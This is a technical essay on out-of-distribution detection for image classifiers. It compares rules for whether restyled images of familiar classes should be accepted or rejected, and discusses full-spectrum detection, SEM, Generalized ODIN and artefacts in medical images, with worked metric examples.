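# Should a classifier reject familiar things in an unfamiliar style when it gets them right?

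## Familiar classes, new styles and the choice to reject

An image classifier assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list chosen before training. The list has no entry for "none of these", so a network trained only on dogs, cats and horses will label a tractor as one of the three, sometimes with high confidence. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the branch of machine learning that tries to catch such cases. A detector computes a score for each input, and the system rejects the input if the score is too low. Rejecting an input means withholding the model's answer and passing the input to something else, usually a person. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey of the field by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), gives the examples of a food classifier that should reject a selfie and a self-driving car that should hand control to the driver when it meets an object absent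 from its training.

Researchers agree about the tractor but disagree about a dog drawn in pencil when every dog in the training set was a photograph, or a chest X-ray from a hospital that supplied none of the training images. In both cases the class is familiar and only the look has changed. Some want the system to accept such inputs, some want it to reject them, and some want it to accept the ones the model gets right and reject the rest.

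Suppose that the classifier of dogs, cats and horses learned from photographs alone, and that five pictures now reach it. The probabilities are invented.

| Group | Picture | Model's answer | Probability the model gives its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| F+ | Photograph of a dog | dog | 0.97 |
| F- | Photograph of a dog curled up in shadow | cat | 0.58 |
| C+ | Careful pencil sketch of a dog | dog | 0.74 |
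| C- | Hurried pencil sketch of a dog | horse | 0.52 |
| N | Photograph of a fox | dog | 0.66 |

F stands for a familiar class in a familiar style, C for a familiar class in a changed style, and N for a new class. A plus or minus shows whether the classifier was right. N has no plus because a new class such as "fox" is not on the classifier's list, so any answer is wrong. *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, by Averly and Chao, sorts test images into the same five groups under longer names. The letter depends on the picture and the training data, but the sign depends on the model, so a better classifier can move the same hurried sketch from C- to C+.

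In standard terms, the sketches are a covariate shift and the fox is a semantic shift. Suppose the training data come from a joint distribution P(X, Y), where X is the input and Y its class. Under a covariate shift, P(X) changes, so pictures look different (another style, sensor or site), but the classes stay the same. Under a semantic shift, P(Y) changes because classes appear that the training data lacked, and P(X) changes with it. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) also requires the link from input to class, P(Y | X), to stay the same under a covariate shift, so that whatever made a picture a dog before still does.

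In practice, the line between familiar and new classes is less clear. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, imagine a classifier of apes and bears that meets an ape of a breed missing from its training data. They call this a "sub-class shift" and treat the class as familiar, though a zoologist might well call it a new class. Averly and Chao point out that a covariate shift becomes a semantic one if "sketch of a dog" counts as a class of its own. New classes also differ in how new they are. Kim, Koo and Hwang (2021) use the example of a classifier of lions and tigers in *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks*. A leopard is close to that classifier's known classes, while a car is far from them.

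### Scores, thresholds and how researchers grade them

A detection score is a function g(x) that gives each input x one number. The system accepts x if g(x) is above a threshold τ and rejects it otherwise. The simplest score in common use is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), shown in the last column of the table. A classifier produces one raw output per class. The softmax function takes the exponential of each output and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the resulting probabilities add up to one. The MSP is the largest of these probabilities. For example, raw outputs of 4, 1 and 0 for dog, cat and horse become probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, so the MSP is 0.936.

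With τ at 0.70, the system classifies the first photograph and the careful sketch and sends the other three pictures to a person. At 0.80, it also sends the careful sketch to a person, even though it had classified it correctly. At 0.60, it accepts the fox and labels it a dog.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found that it gave its answers an average probability of 91%. Taken at face value, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is therefore a poor guide to how likely the model is to be right. It still works as a detection score because correct answers on familiar inputs tend to score even higher, and thresholding depends only on how the scores rank.

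AUROC measures how good that ranking is without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random input from the group to accept scores higher than a random input from the group to reject, so guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. Suppose the system should accept the first photograph and the careful sketch and reject the other three pictures. Pairing each picture to accept with each one to reject makes six pairs, and the invented scores order all six correctly. If the fox had scored 0.80, it would have ranked above the careful sketch, and AUROC would have been five in six, or 83%.

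FPR95 is the share of inputs a system should reject that it accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the inputs it should accept. If that threshold passes 950 of 1,000 good inputs and 300 of 1,000 bad ones, FPR95 is 30%. FPR95 often gives a less favorable picture than AUROC. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested it against cropped pictures from another collection, Tiny ImageNet. MSP reached an AUROC of 95.3%, but its FPR95 was 34.7%, meaning it accepted about a third of the pictures it should have rejected. Their method, ODIN, which rescales the network's outputs and slightly alters each image before scoring it, raised AUROC to 99.1% and lowered FPR95 to 4.3%.

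Papers differ in which inputs they call positive, so anyone comparing them has to check. Liang and colleagues call the familiar inputs positive, and Averly and Chao the inputs that the system should accept. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for OOD detectors, treats new classes as positive, and a high score leads to rejection. AUROC is the same either way, as Hendrycks and Gimpel noted, because flipping the sign of every score and swapping the two groups leaves each comparison intact, but FPR95 depends on the choice. Suppose a system accepts inputs that score above a threshold. Of 100 good inputs, 90 score 0.9 and 10 score 0.5, while 100 bad inputs all score 0.6. To accept 95 of the good inputs, the threshold has to drop below 0.5, which lets in every bad input and makes FPR95 100%. If the bad inputs are positive, the threshold has to reject 95 of them. It can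 sit just above 0.6, where it wrongly rejects 10 good inputs, so FPR95 is 10%. The 95% should refer to the inputs that the system should accept.

### Five rules for five groups

Both measures require someone to decide beforehand which inputs the classifier should accept, and researchers have decided this in at least five ways.

Under the most common convention, semantic-shift-only rejection, the system rejects new classes and accepts everything else, and the tests contain no restyled pictures. Full-spectrum OOD detection, which Zhang and colleagues adopt in their benchmark, adds restyled pictures and requires the system to accept them. The reject-all-shift rule, which Averly and Chao associate with a method named Generalized ODIN, requires the system to reject them. Under unified open-set recognition (UOSR), the system accepts what the model classifies correctly and rejects its mistakes along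 with the new classes. Kim and colleagues proposed this rule as "unknown detection", and Cen, Luan and colleagues (2023) studied it under its present name in *The Devil Is in the Wrongly-classified Samples*. Averly and Chao's own model-specific rule applies the same principle to covariate shift.

| Rule | F+ | F- | C+ | C- | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic-shift-only | accept | accept | untested | untested | reject |
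| Full-spectrum | accept | accept | accept | accept | reject |
| Reject-all-shift | accept | accept | reject | reject | reject |
| UOSR | accept | reject | untested | untested | reject |
| Model-specific | accept | reject | accept | reject | reject |

All five rules accept F+ and reject N, so the disputed columns are C+, C- and F-. Only the reject-all-shift rule rejects C+, the careful sketch that the model gets right. Full-spectrum detection and the model-specific rule both accept C+ but disagree about C-, the hurried sketch, and F-, the dog in shadow. Full-spectrum detection accepts both images because they show dogs, even though the model labels them "horse" and "cat", whereas the model-specific rule rejects them because those labels are wrong. A defender of full-spectrum detection can reply that a wrong label on a familiar class is the classifier's error and should be fixed by improving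 the classifier. This fits Zhang and colleagues' description of the ideal system as one that copes with new styles and detects new classes.

Semantic-shift-only rejection matches both full-spectrum detection and the reject-all-shift rule in every column that its tests cover, so a detector can do very well on those tests whether it accepts or rejects sketches. The untested cells matter because a deployed system must accept or reject any sketch it receives. Tests of UOSR have the same gap. Cen and colleagues divide their test inputs into correctly classified, wrongly classified and new, while Kim and colleagues use familiar, near-new and far-new classes, and neither team adds familiar classes in an unfamiliar style. Some earlier conventional tests probably even counted familiar classes as things to reject, because they used all of Tiny ImageNet, from which Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203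 images that overlapped with CIFAR.

The rules also differ in what one needs to know to apply them. For the first two in the table, the picture and the list of classes are enough. The reject-all-shift rule also requires knowing which styles the training data contained. None of the three takes the classifier's answer into account, and Jaeger and colleagues object to this. They observe that most work on OOD detection states that its purpose is to catch a classifier's failures, but then grades detectors against an outlier label that doesn't depend on the classifier. A detector therefore earns credit for keeping the dog in shadow even though the classifier gets it wrong. They accept that such a label suits anomaly detection, where there is often no classification task behind the detector. UOSR and the model-specific rule do require the classifier's answer, so the correct decision about a given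 picture can change whenever someone retrains the model.

A detector's measured performance depends heavily on the rule used to judge it. The five invented scores give an AUROC of 100% under the model-specific rule and UOSR. The same scores give 67% under the reject-all-shift rule, because the careful sketch and the fox both score higher than the dog in shadow. They give 50%, no better than guessing, under full-spectrum detection and semantic-shift-only rejection. The example favours the rules based on correctness because its probabilities follow correctness closely, as MSP tends to do.

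### How the question came apart

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested maximum softmax probability (MSP) on both halves of the problem, predicting when a classifier will err on a test input and detecting when an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. On CIFAR-10, MSP separated correct predictions from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 93%, and CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 95%. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with a hundred classes, the AUROCs were 87% and 91%. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection".

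The paper leaves some doubt about where F- belongs when the test includes new classes. One passage describes the familiar group as the correctly classified test images, another as all the test images. The chance-level figures fit the first description better. Against random noise, familiar images make up 49% of the mix for CIFAR-10 but 43% for CIFAR-100. Both test sets hold 10,000 images, but the CIFAR-100 classifier made far more mistakes, which would leave fewer images in the familiar group under the first description.

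Hendrycks and Gimpel's idea of "out-of-distribution" was broader than the one that later became standard. For images they used new classes and noise, but they also included covariate shifts in text and speech. They tested a classifier that sorted film reviews into positive and negative on reviews of other products, and they tested speech recognisers on familiar recordings with airport or street noise mixed in. In one of the speech experiments the network's error rate rose only from 29.69% on clean recordings to 30.43% on distorted ones, so about seven in ten of the noisy snippets were C+. In a precursor to the reject-all-shift rule, Hendrycks and Gimpel still wanted the detector to flag them, because knowing that an input is unusual may matter in practice even when it does not much confuse the network.

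Later work addressed either the detection of unfamiliar images or the detection of misclassified ones. Liang and colleagues studied only the first, testing their detector with pictures from other datasets and with noise. They wrote that correct classification was equally important but easy to add by running the images the detector accepted through the network. Their CIFAR-100 network misclassified 22.37% of the test images, so even a detector that was perfect by their measure would have let through wrong answers for more than a fifth of familiar images. Kim and colleagues compared the benchmarks and found that research on misclassification detection mostly used a single dataset with no new classes. In 2023, *OpenMix*, which proposed a method for detecting misclassified inputs, still described that problem as under-explored compared with OOD detection.

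Jaeger and colleagues counted four fields in which researchers claimed to catch a classifier's failures, each with its own metrics and baselines: misclassification detection, OOD detection, selective classification (in which a model may decline to answer) and the study of predictive uncertainty. With a few exceptions, researchers in these fields did not test on covariate shift, although robustness researchers had already built many test sets for it. Those sets used blurred images, new domains and photographs from other sites to measure how often classifiers stay right when the style changes.

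## Accepting every familiar class: digits and chest X-rays from new sources

Full-spectrum OOD detection began as an attempt to include test sets like these when evaluating detectors. In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) objected that researchers either left restyled pictures of familiar classes out of their tests or counted them as images to reject. They argued that both practices contradict machine learning's main goal of generalising beyond the training data. A classifier that has learned what a dog looks like should recognise one in a sketch, and a detector that rejects the sketch prevents the system from using that ability. They wanted a detector that responds to changes of class but not of style.

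### The benchmarks

To test for this, they built three benchmarks. In DIGITS, the classifier learns from the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of white handwritten digits on black. The familiar test images are 10,000 more from MNIST, 9,298 from USPS (digits scanned from American mail) and 26,032 from SVHN (colour photographs of house numbers). The USPS and SVHN images are covariate-shifted, but they show the same ten digits as MNIST, so the detector should accept them.

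The new classes in DIGITS are split into a near group and a far group. The near group is notMNIST, which has the letters A to J in many typefaces, and FashionMNIST, which has small grey pictures of clothes. Both resemble MNIST, with a pale shape on a dark background. The far group is textures, everyday objects and scenes. The detector should reject a typed letter A and accept a photographed house number, but a detector that goes by appearance will do the opposite, because the letter looks much more like an MNIST digit than the house number does.

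The COVID benchmark is meant to resemble a problem a hospital might face. The classifier learns to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays from one image bank in the Valencia region of Spain, using 2,443 positive and 2,501 negative cases. The shifted images are 132 X-rays from the ActualMed collection and 243 from Hannover Medical School. The near new classes are 544 CT images of COVID-19 and 200 X-rays of bones, and the far ones are handwritten digits, textures and ordinary photographs.

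The third benchmark, OBJECTS, is based on CIFAR-10. Its shifted images are 10,000 ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes and corrupted copies of CIFAR-10 pictures.

### Subtracting the style

Yang and colleagues also proposed a detection score, SEM, that is supposed to ignore style. Let x be the features a neural network computes from an image. Suppose x has a semantic part x_s, which represents what the image shows, and a non-semantic part x_n, which represents its style. The ideal score would be log p(x_s), the log-probability of the content under the training data. A dog would score high in any style, and a tractor would score low.

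Nobody knows how to extract x_s cleanly, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge, so they reach it indirectly. They assume that content and style are independent:

p(x) = p(x_s) · p(x_n)

Dividing both sides by p(x_n) and taking logarithms gives the score:

SEM(x) = log p(x_s) = log p(x) − log p(x_n)

Yang and colleagues estimate both terms on the right from the network's features. For p(x), they use the features in the last layers, which mix content and style. For p(x_n), they use the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the first convolutional layer. Each channel records where a simple pattern, such as an edge, occurs in the image. Its mean and standard deviation describe brightness, contrast and texture but not where anything is in the image, and earlier work on style transfer had found that these statistics capture an image's style well. They then fit a mixture of Gaussian distributions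 to each set of features from the training images and use the fitted mixtures to compute the two probabilities.

An example with invented numbers shows what the subtraction does.

| Picture | log p(x) | log p(x_n) | SEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 7 from MNIST | −20 | −5 | −15 |
| House number 7 | −45 | −30 | −15 |
| Typed letter A | −40 | −6 | −34 |

The letter scores higher than the house number on log p(x) alone, because its familiar style makes up for its unfamiliar shape. With the style term subtracted, the house number scores the same as the handwritten 7, and the letter scores well below both.

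The independence assumption is doubtful even for digits. An 8 uses more ink than a 1, so the average brightness of an image is evidence of which digit it shows. In a chest X-ray, infection clouds the lungs, which changes the brightness and contrast that SEM treats as style. Without independence, p(x) equals p(x_n) · p(x_s | x_n), and the subtraction gives log p(x_s | x_n), the log-probability of the content given the style. An image of a familiar class would then score lower if the training data associated its style with another class. If a style never occurred in training, the data provide no estimate of p(x_s | x_n), so the method depends most on the independence assumption in the cases it was designed for.

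The two mixtures also describe different features from different layers, and the fitting does not make them consistent with each other. So even if content and style were independent, subtracting one estimate from the other would only approximate log p(x_s).

Yang and colleagues also fine-tune the network before computing the scores. They blend training images to make artificial outliers, then train the network so that the style statistics of real training images cluster tightly and those of the blends lie further away. On DIGITS, fine-tuning raised SEM's AUROC from 83.03% to 88.47% on the near classes and from 56.65% to 69.73% on the far ones. Much of that gain came from the extra classification training, which on its own raised AUROC to 86.55% and 64.61%.

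### What house numbers did to the scores

The table gives the FPR95 that Yang and colleagues report for DIGITS. Only MNIST digits count as familiar in the old test, while the full-spectrum test also includes USPS digits and house numbers. The style-only score is log p(x_n) by itself.

| New classes | MSP, old test | MSP, full-spectrum | SEM, old test | SEM, full-spectrum | Style only, old test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
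| notMNIST | 43.09% | 99.97% | 2.64% | 10.93% | 0.78% |
| FashionMNIST | 2.54% | 99.90% | 40.09% | 68.63% | 0.00% |
| Textures | 2.43% | 94.89% | 90.69% | 90.90% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.05% | 98.01% | 54.43% | 91.57% | 0.00% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 6.28% | 97.98% | 59.52% | 93.39% | 0.00% |
| Places365 | 9.92% | 98.68% | 58.07% | 94.15% | 0.00% |

With house numbers in the familiar group, MSP accepts practically every typed letter. Its AUROC on notMNIST is 32.54%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so a random letter scored higher than a random familiar digit about two times in three. This is mostly due to the house numbers. If the three familiar sets were pooled, house numbers made up 57% of the pool, and a threshold that accepted 95% of it had to accept at least 91% of them. The network was unsure about many house numbers, so the threshold had to be very low.

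The last column is the best argument for changing the test. A score built only from the first layer's brightness and contrast statistics, which carry almost no information about what the picture shows, beat MSP on every set and was nearly perfect. Doing well on the old test is therefore poor evidence that a detector recognises new classes. Yang and colleagues ran this comparison only with MNIST as the training set, and MNIST has an unusually uniform style, so the result doesn't show that style alone would solve every older benchmark.

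SEM works as intended on notMNIST, where it accepts 10.93% of the letters, but it is much weaker on the four far sets. Its mean FPR95 there is 92.50%, so a system using it would accept about nine in ten textures, objects and scenes. Yang and colleagues explain that older detectors use the change of style, which is sometimes enough to detect distant classes. The formula suggests a related reason, because subtracting log p(x_n) raises the score of any picture with an odd style, whatever it shows. House numbers need that increase, but textures and landscapes get it too. In the old test, where no familiar image needs it, SEM accepted 90.69% of the textures, while MSP accepted 2.43%.

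Subtracting the style also helps less than one would expect from the derivation. On the near classes in the full-spectrum version of DIGITS, log p(x) alone had an AUROC of 87.28%, and subtracting the style added only about one point. On the far classes, the subtraction added about nine points, from 60.80% to 69.73%, but the style-only score was higher, at 72.58%.

SEM's lead is smaller on OBJECTS. Its mean AUROC on near classes is 75.73%, against 72.50% for the next-best method, which scores an image by the Mahalanobis distance between its features and those of the training classes. SEM's FPR95 is 86.77%, slightly worse than the 82.71% of the energy score, which combines the network's raw outputs for all classes into one number.

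SEM did best on the chest X-rays. It accepted 2.24% of the CT images and 14.50% of the bone X-rays, while MSP accepted 99.80% and 97.00%. Among the far classes, SEM rejected every handwritten digit but accepted 85.58% of the CIFAR-10 photographs. Yang and colleagues describe SEM as far ahead on the far classes as well, but in their results the Mahalanobis score has a slightly higher average AUROC on those classes, at 82.42% to SEM's 81.72%.

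### The answers nobody checked

Yang and colleagues evaluate detectors by FPR95, AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve. A classifier that read every house number as a 1 would get the same results on these measures as one that read them all correctly, provided the detection scores were the same. The paper reports no classification accuracy for USPS, SVHN or any other shifted set, so readers can't tell how many of the 35,330 shifted digits were C+ and how many were C-.

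MSP's collapse is hard to interpret without that accuracy figure. MSP tends to be low when a classifier is wrong, so if the network misread most of the house numbers, the low scores were appropriate and MSP lost points on the benchmark for rejecting wrong answers. If the network read them correctly, the fault was in MSP. I think misreading is more likely, since the network was small and had seen only white handwriting on black.

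The 95% target makes this worse. In a pool of 45,330 familiar digits, a threshold that accepts 95% can reject only about 2,270. If the network misread more than 9% of the house numbers, it made more mistakes than the threshold could reject, so even a perfect detector had to accept some wrong answers to reach the target.

The appeal to generalisation has the same gap. A classifier generalises to house numbers when it reads them correctly, so generalisation is a good reason to accept C+. But when the classifier calls a 7 a 1, it has already failed to generalise, and accepting its answer doesn't correct the error.

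In COVID, even an accuracy figure would be misleading, because all 375 shifted X-rays show infected patients. If the classifier treated some quirk of Hannover's machines as a sign of infection, it would label every Hannover X-ray positive and score 100% on the 243 images, but it would also raise a false alarm for every healthy patient there. The new classes don't test medical knowledge either, because none of them is a chest X-ray. A detector that recognised chest X-rays but couldn't identify signs of COVID-19 could get a perfect score.

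### Full-spectrum detection on ImageNet

Zhang and colleagues applied the proposal to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, and reported accuracy alongside detection. Their benchmark adds three shifted sets to the ordinary test photographs. ImageNet-C contains pictures with blur, noise and other corruptions, ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions, and ImageNet-V2 contains newly collected photographs. The new classes are the same as in the standard test, so results from the two tests are directly comparable.

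They give two reasons why an ideal system should accept the shifted pictures. A person sorting dogs from cars would not call an oddly styled dog unknown, and rejecting shifted pictures wastes the classifier's ability to handle them. But the person can see that the picture shows a dog, and the classifier may not be able to. The second reason holds only where the classifier's answer is right.

Zhang and colleagues' formal definition of "out-of-distribution" also fits awkwardly with the rule. It covers any distribution that puts nearly all its probability where the training distribution has almost none. Read literally, it includes pencil sketches if the training set has only photographs. But for the benchmark they go by the list of classes, so a sketch of a dog counts as familiar.

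Most detectors lost more than ten points of AUROC on near classes when the shifted pictures were counted as familiar. MSP fell from 76.02% to 60.79%. MOS, which sorts classes into broader groups before choosing among them, had the smallest drop, from 72.85% to 66.17%. Varied training images also helped. AugMix, which trains a network on blends of altered copies of each image, raised the near-class AUROC of the detector SHE from 61.21% to 69.66%.

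The accuracy column matters more to anyone planning to act on the answers. The standard network classified 76.18% of the ordinary test photographs correctly, but only 54.35% of the familiar images in the full-spectrum test. Zhang and colleagues don't break the second figure down by shifted set. A perfect full-spectrum detector would accept all these images, and the network would misclassify about 46 in every 100. Even if a system rejected five of every 100 and all five were mistakes, about 41 of the 95 accepted answers would still be wrong. AugMix raised full-spectrum accuracy to 57.46%, a much smaller gain than it gave SHE in detection.

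Two papers from 2026 show that the full-spectrum test is still hard. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) ran more than 20 detectors on it. The paper's own method, RAS, replaces each value in a network's next-to-last layer with the average value at the same rank across training images. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (Dai, Chen and Yu, 2026) proposed OCO, which divides a picture into parts, predicts a class for each part and checks whether that combination of classes occurred in training. The table gives AUROC averaged over the same five sets of new classes.

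| Detector | Network | Standard test | Full-spectrum test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | ResNet-50 | 84.03% | 66.67% |
| RAS | ResNet-50 | 86.55% | 70.25% |
| ASH | ResNet-50 | 89.68% | 76.25% |
| OCO | ViT | 86.04% | 73.21% |
| OCO | DINOv2 | 87.75% | 77.40% |

ASH, an older method that removes the weaker values in the next-to-last layer and rescales the rest, had the highest average in Guglielmo and Masana's comparison, but scores varied widely between datasets. On SSB-hard, whose classes are similar to ImageNet's, ASH reached 54.66%, a little above guessing, and OCO with DINOv2 reached 58.25%. On iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs, ASH reached 89.23% and OCO with DINOv2 reached 90.75%.

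Scores fell further on ImageNet-200, a version of the benchmark with 200 classes. ASH again came first, but with an average of 67.18%. One likely reason is that renditions make up a larger share of the images the detector should accept. The smaller benchmark keeps all of ImageNet-R but only a fifth of the classes from the ordinary photographs, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-V2. Dai and colleagues found that an ordinary classifier named only 44.84% of those renditions correctly, so this benchmark, too, counts a detector as correct for accepting many images that the classifier gets wrong.

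Researchers have not settled on the full-spectrum rule. Regmi (2025), in *AdaSCALE*, treats new classes as the main target of OOD detection and robustness to covariate shift as a highly desirable extra. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) counts restyled pictures from ObjectNet as familiar in one test but labels sketches of familiar classes "closed-set OOD data" in a variant of that test. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) takes its comparison methods from Zhang and colleagues' software but reverses their rule by rewarding a detector for telling ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R apart from ordinary photographs. A score could satisfy both rules by ranking ordinary photographs highest, renditions next and new classes last, but a system with a single threshold would still have to either accept or reject the renditions.

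## Rejecting every shifted input: medical images with artefacts

Two years before the full-spectrum proposal, Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, took the opposite view of restyled pictures. They wanted a deployed classifier to avoid answering when an image shows a new class, and to reject a low-confidence answer when an image shows a familiar class in a new form, such as a cartoon or a sketch. They observed that a model generally can't distinguish these cases. So they used a single variable d, which indicates only whether an input comes from the training distribution, and argued that estimating it would handle both.

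The variable also gave them an explanation for overconfidence. An ordinary classifier takes for granted that its input comes from the training distribution (d_in), so what it estimates is

p(y | d_in, x) = p(y, d_in | x) / p(d_in | x)

For a strange image, both quantities on the right should be small. If they are 0.09 and 0.1, the classifier reports a probability of 0.9. Hsu and colleagues therefore built a network that computes the raw output for each class i as a quotient, h_i(x) / g(x), and used the largest h_i(x) as the detection score. They trained the network only on familiar images. Its structure encourages h_i and g to match the two probabilities but doesn't guarantee that they will.

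They tested the method on DomainNet, which contains images of 345 classes of object in several styles. The network learned 173 of the classes from photographs, and the detector had to separate photographs of those classes from everything else.

| Images to reject | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, Generalized ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of new classes | 75.1% | 69.8% |
| Sketches of familiar classes | 75.5% | 84.5% |
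| Sketches of new classes | 81.8% | 89.1% |
| Infographics of familiar classes | 79.6% | 89.0% |
| Quick drawings of familiar classes | 78.8% | 96.9% |

The new method gained nine points on familiar sketches and lost five on photographs of new classes. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar photographs, it rejected 37.5% of the familiar sketches.

Hsu and colleagues set out to reject low-confidence answers about sketches, but a detector scores better in their test if it rejects every sketch, including those that the network classifies correctly (C+). They give no separate reason for rejecting correct answers, though researchers in medical imaging have since offered some.

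### Ink and colour charts on pictures of skin

Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, trained a network to classify pictures of skin lesions as malignant or benign, using 25,266 images from the public ISIC collection that contained no rulers, ink marks or colour charts. They then tested detectors on ISIC images with such artefacts, 8,964 with a colour chart and 2,358 with ink.

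They also trained a network to recognise enlarged hearts in chest X-rays and pasted a small square onto the test images. A third set of experiments used photographs of metal nuts and pills, some marked with ink. The team counted the ink as a semantic shift, because it was a new kind of defect, but counted the artefacts on skin pictures and X-rays as covariate shifts.

The inked skin pictures come from the same source as the training images, and only the artefact is new. Anthony and colleagues chose this kind of shift because a detector has to find it in the image itself. Metadata can identify a new device or hospital, but it doesn't record that someone drew on the patient's skin.

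Anthony and colleagues found that detectors were better at finding hard-to-detect artefacts when the artefact had a similar colour to the part of the image that the classifier relies on. This is the reverse of what one would expect, which is that artefacts are easier to detect the less they resemble the training images. Skin lesions are reddish brown, and a detector based on Mahalanobis distance had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black ink. They named the effect after a psychology experiment in which people counting the passes of basketball players in white shirts often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit. Later experiments found that people are more likely to notice an unexpected object if it looks like what they are watching.

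The team ran 40 detectors in 3,795 configurations. On the real skin artefacts, detectors that use a network's internal features had an AUROC that was on average 7.1 points lower for dissimilar colours. The average drop was 1.5 points for detectors that use the network's outputs or its next-to-last layer.

The X-rays give the best evidence that the classifier's task causes the effect. An enlarged heart appears as a bright region, and AUROC for detecting the square fell by 6.31% when the square changed from very bright to very dark. The team then darkened the heart in every image and retrained the network. This made dark squares easier to detect than bright ones, and AUROC fell by 4.28% as the square went from dark to bright.

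A likely cause is the way many detectors measure distance. The Mahalanobis score divides each squared deviation from the training features by the variance of the training data in that direction. A deviation of 3 units where the variance is 1 adds 9 to the squared distance, but a deviation of 6 units where the variance is 9 adds only 4. Anthony and colleagues found that an artefact's colour tends to move features along high-variance directions (a rank correlation of 0.47), so a large colour change can add little to the distance. Removing the five directions most sensitive to colour narrowed the gap for several detectors.

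The result for red ink is based on only 22 images with red ink alone, compared with 839 with black ink and 1,481 with purple. The 25 training runs used for the significance test vary the network but reuse the same few images. The evidence from colour charts is stronger, because most colours have hundreds of images. The team also recoloured the charts digitally, and most detectors still did worse on dissimilar colours. All these figures somewhat overstate the detectors' performance, because the team chose the best configuration for each type of artefact after seeing the results.

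The classifier was also less accurate on images with ink. Its accuracy was 20 percentage points lower with purple ink than on clean images, and 9 points lower with black ink. The ink may not explain the whole drop, since doctors may be more likely to draw around lesions that are hard to judge. Even if it does, most of the answers could still be right. A classifier that got 85% of clean images right (an invented figure) would get 76% of those with black ink right. For every 100 images with black ink, the reject-all-shift rule would withhold 76 correct answers to stop 24 wrong ones, 15 of which the classifier would have made without the ink.

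### When the picture no longer contains the answer

In a supplement to their paper, Anthony and colleagues defend treating such images as out-of-distribution. They accept that many covariate shifts are harmless and that researchers have not agreed on which shifts a model should handle and which it should flag. But some shifts hide, distort or remove the visual cues that a diagnosis depends on, which makes the task ill-posed even though the classes are the same.

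Suppose ink completely covers a malignant lesion. The true label is still "malignant", but a benign lesion under the same ink would produce the same picture, so no classifier could tell them apart. If one lesion in five is malignant, a network that labels every such picture "benign" will be right 80% of the time, but its answers will give no information about any individual patient. Anthony and colleagues would discard all these answers, including the ones that are right by coincidence. A doctor can wipe off the ink and look again.

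This is a good reason to reject some of C+, but it applies to far fewer images than a rule that rejects every shifted input. It also fits poorly with the usual definition of covariate shift, which requires P(Y | X) to stay the same. A pencil sketch of a dog still shows a dog, but an artefact can hide the lesion. A clean picture of the lesion might make malignancy 95% likely, whereas the covered one leaves it at the 20% rate for lesions in general.

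Most of the artefacts in the experiments probably leave the evidence visible. The squares cover 1% of an X-ray, too little to hide a heart, and the team kept only colour charts that take up less than a tenth of the picture. They sorted the inked images by ink colour, which doesn't show how much of the lesion the ink hides. If a dermatologist can still read the lesion, the task is well-posed and the fault lies with the classifier.

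The supplement also cites Averly and Chao, and Zhang and colleagues' OpenOOD v1.5, as work that treats covariate shifts as out-of-distribution, though in both, the system should accept C+.

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), a set of three medical benchmarks, comes closer to separating images with the evidence from images without it. In one benchmark, a network names the surgical instrument in frames from videos of gall bladder operations, where smoke from burning tissue can fill the view. The team labelled a smoky frame "medium" if the instrument was still clearly distinguishable and "heavy" if it no longer was. OpenMIBOOD counts both as covariate-shifted, but missing evidence is a reason to reject only the heavy frames.

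### Scanners that nobody has tested

A hospital might also reject a readable image because nobody has tested the classifier under the conditions that produced it. Suppose that trials on three types of scanner found an error rate of 8%. A doctor who knows this can decide how much weight to give the classifier's answer. If today's scan comes from a fourth type, the classifier may still classify it correctly, but the doctor has no measured error rate for that type of scanner.

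Unlike the argument from missing evidence, this one applies to every image from the fourth scanner, whether or not the answer is right, so it gives the reject-all-shift rule its broadest support. It also fits how medical devices reach hospitals, since a manufacturer's evidence of safety comes from particular tests. Anthony and colleagues add that recent American and European guidance highlights the need for machine-learning systems to handle out-of-distribution inputs. They cite the US Food and Drug Administration's 2024 recommendations on planned changes to AI device software and the European Commission's 2021 proposal for its AI Act. But a system could also handle an unfamiliar scan by showing its answer with a caution.

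The rule also makes the wrong comparison for this purpose, because it compares each input with the training data, whereas the argument concerns the conditions in which the device was tested. A manufacturer might train a network on scans from one machine, then show in trials that it works on scans from that machine and four others. The reject-all-shift rule would reject scans from the other four, despite the evidence that the network can read them. The hospital may not need a detector to catch scans from untested machines, because software can compare the machine named in the image's metadata with a list of tested models.

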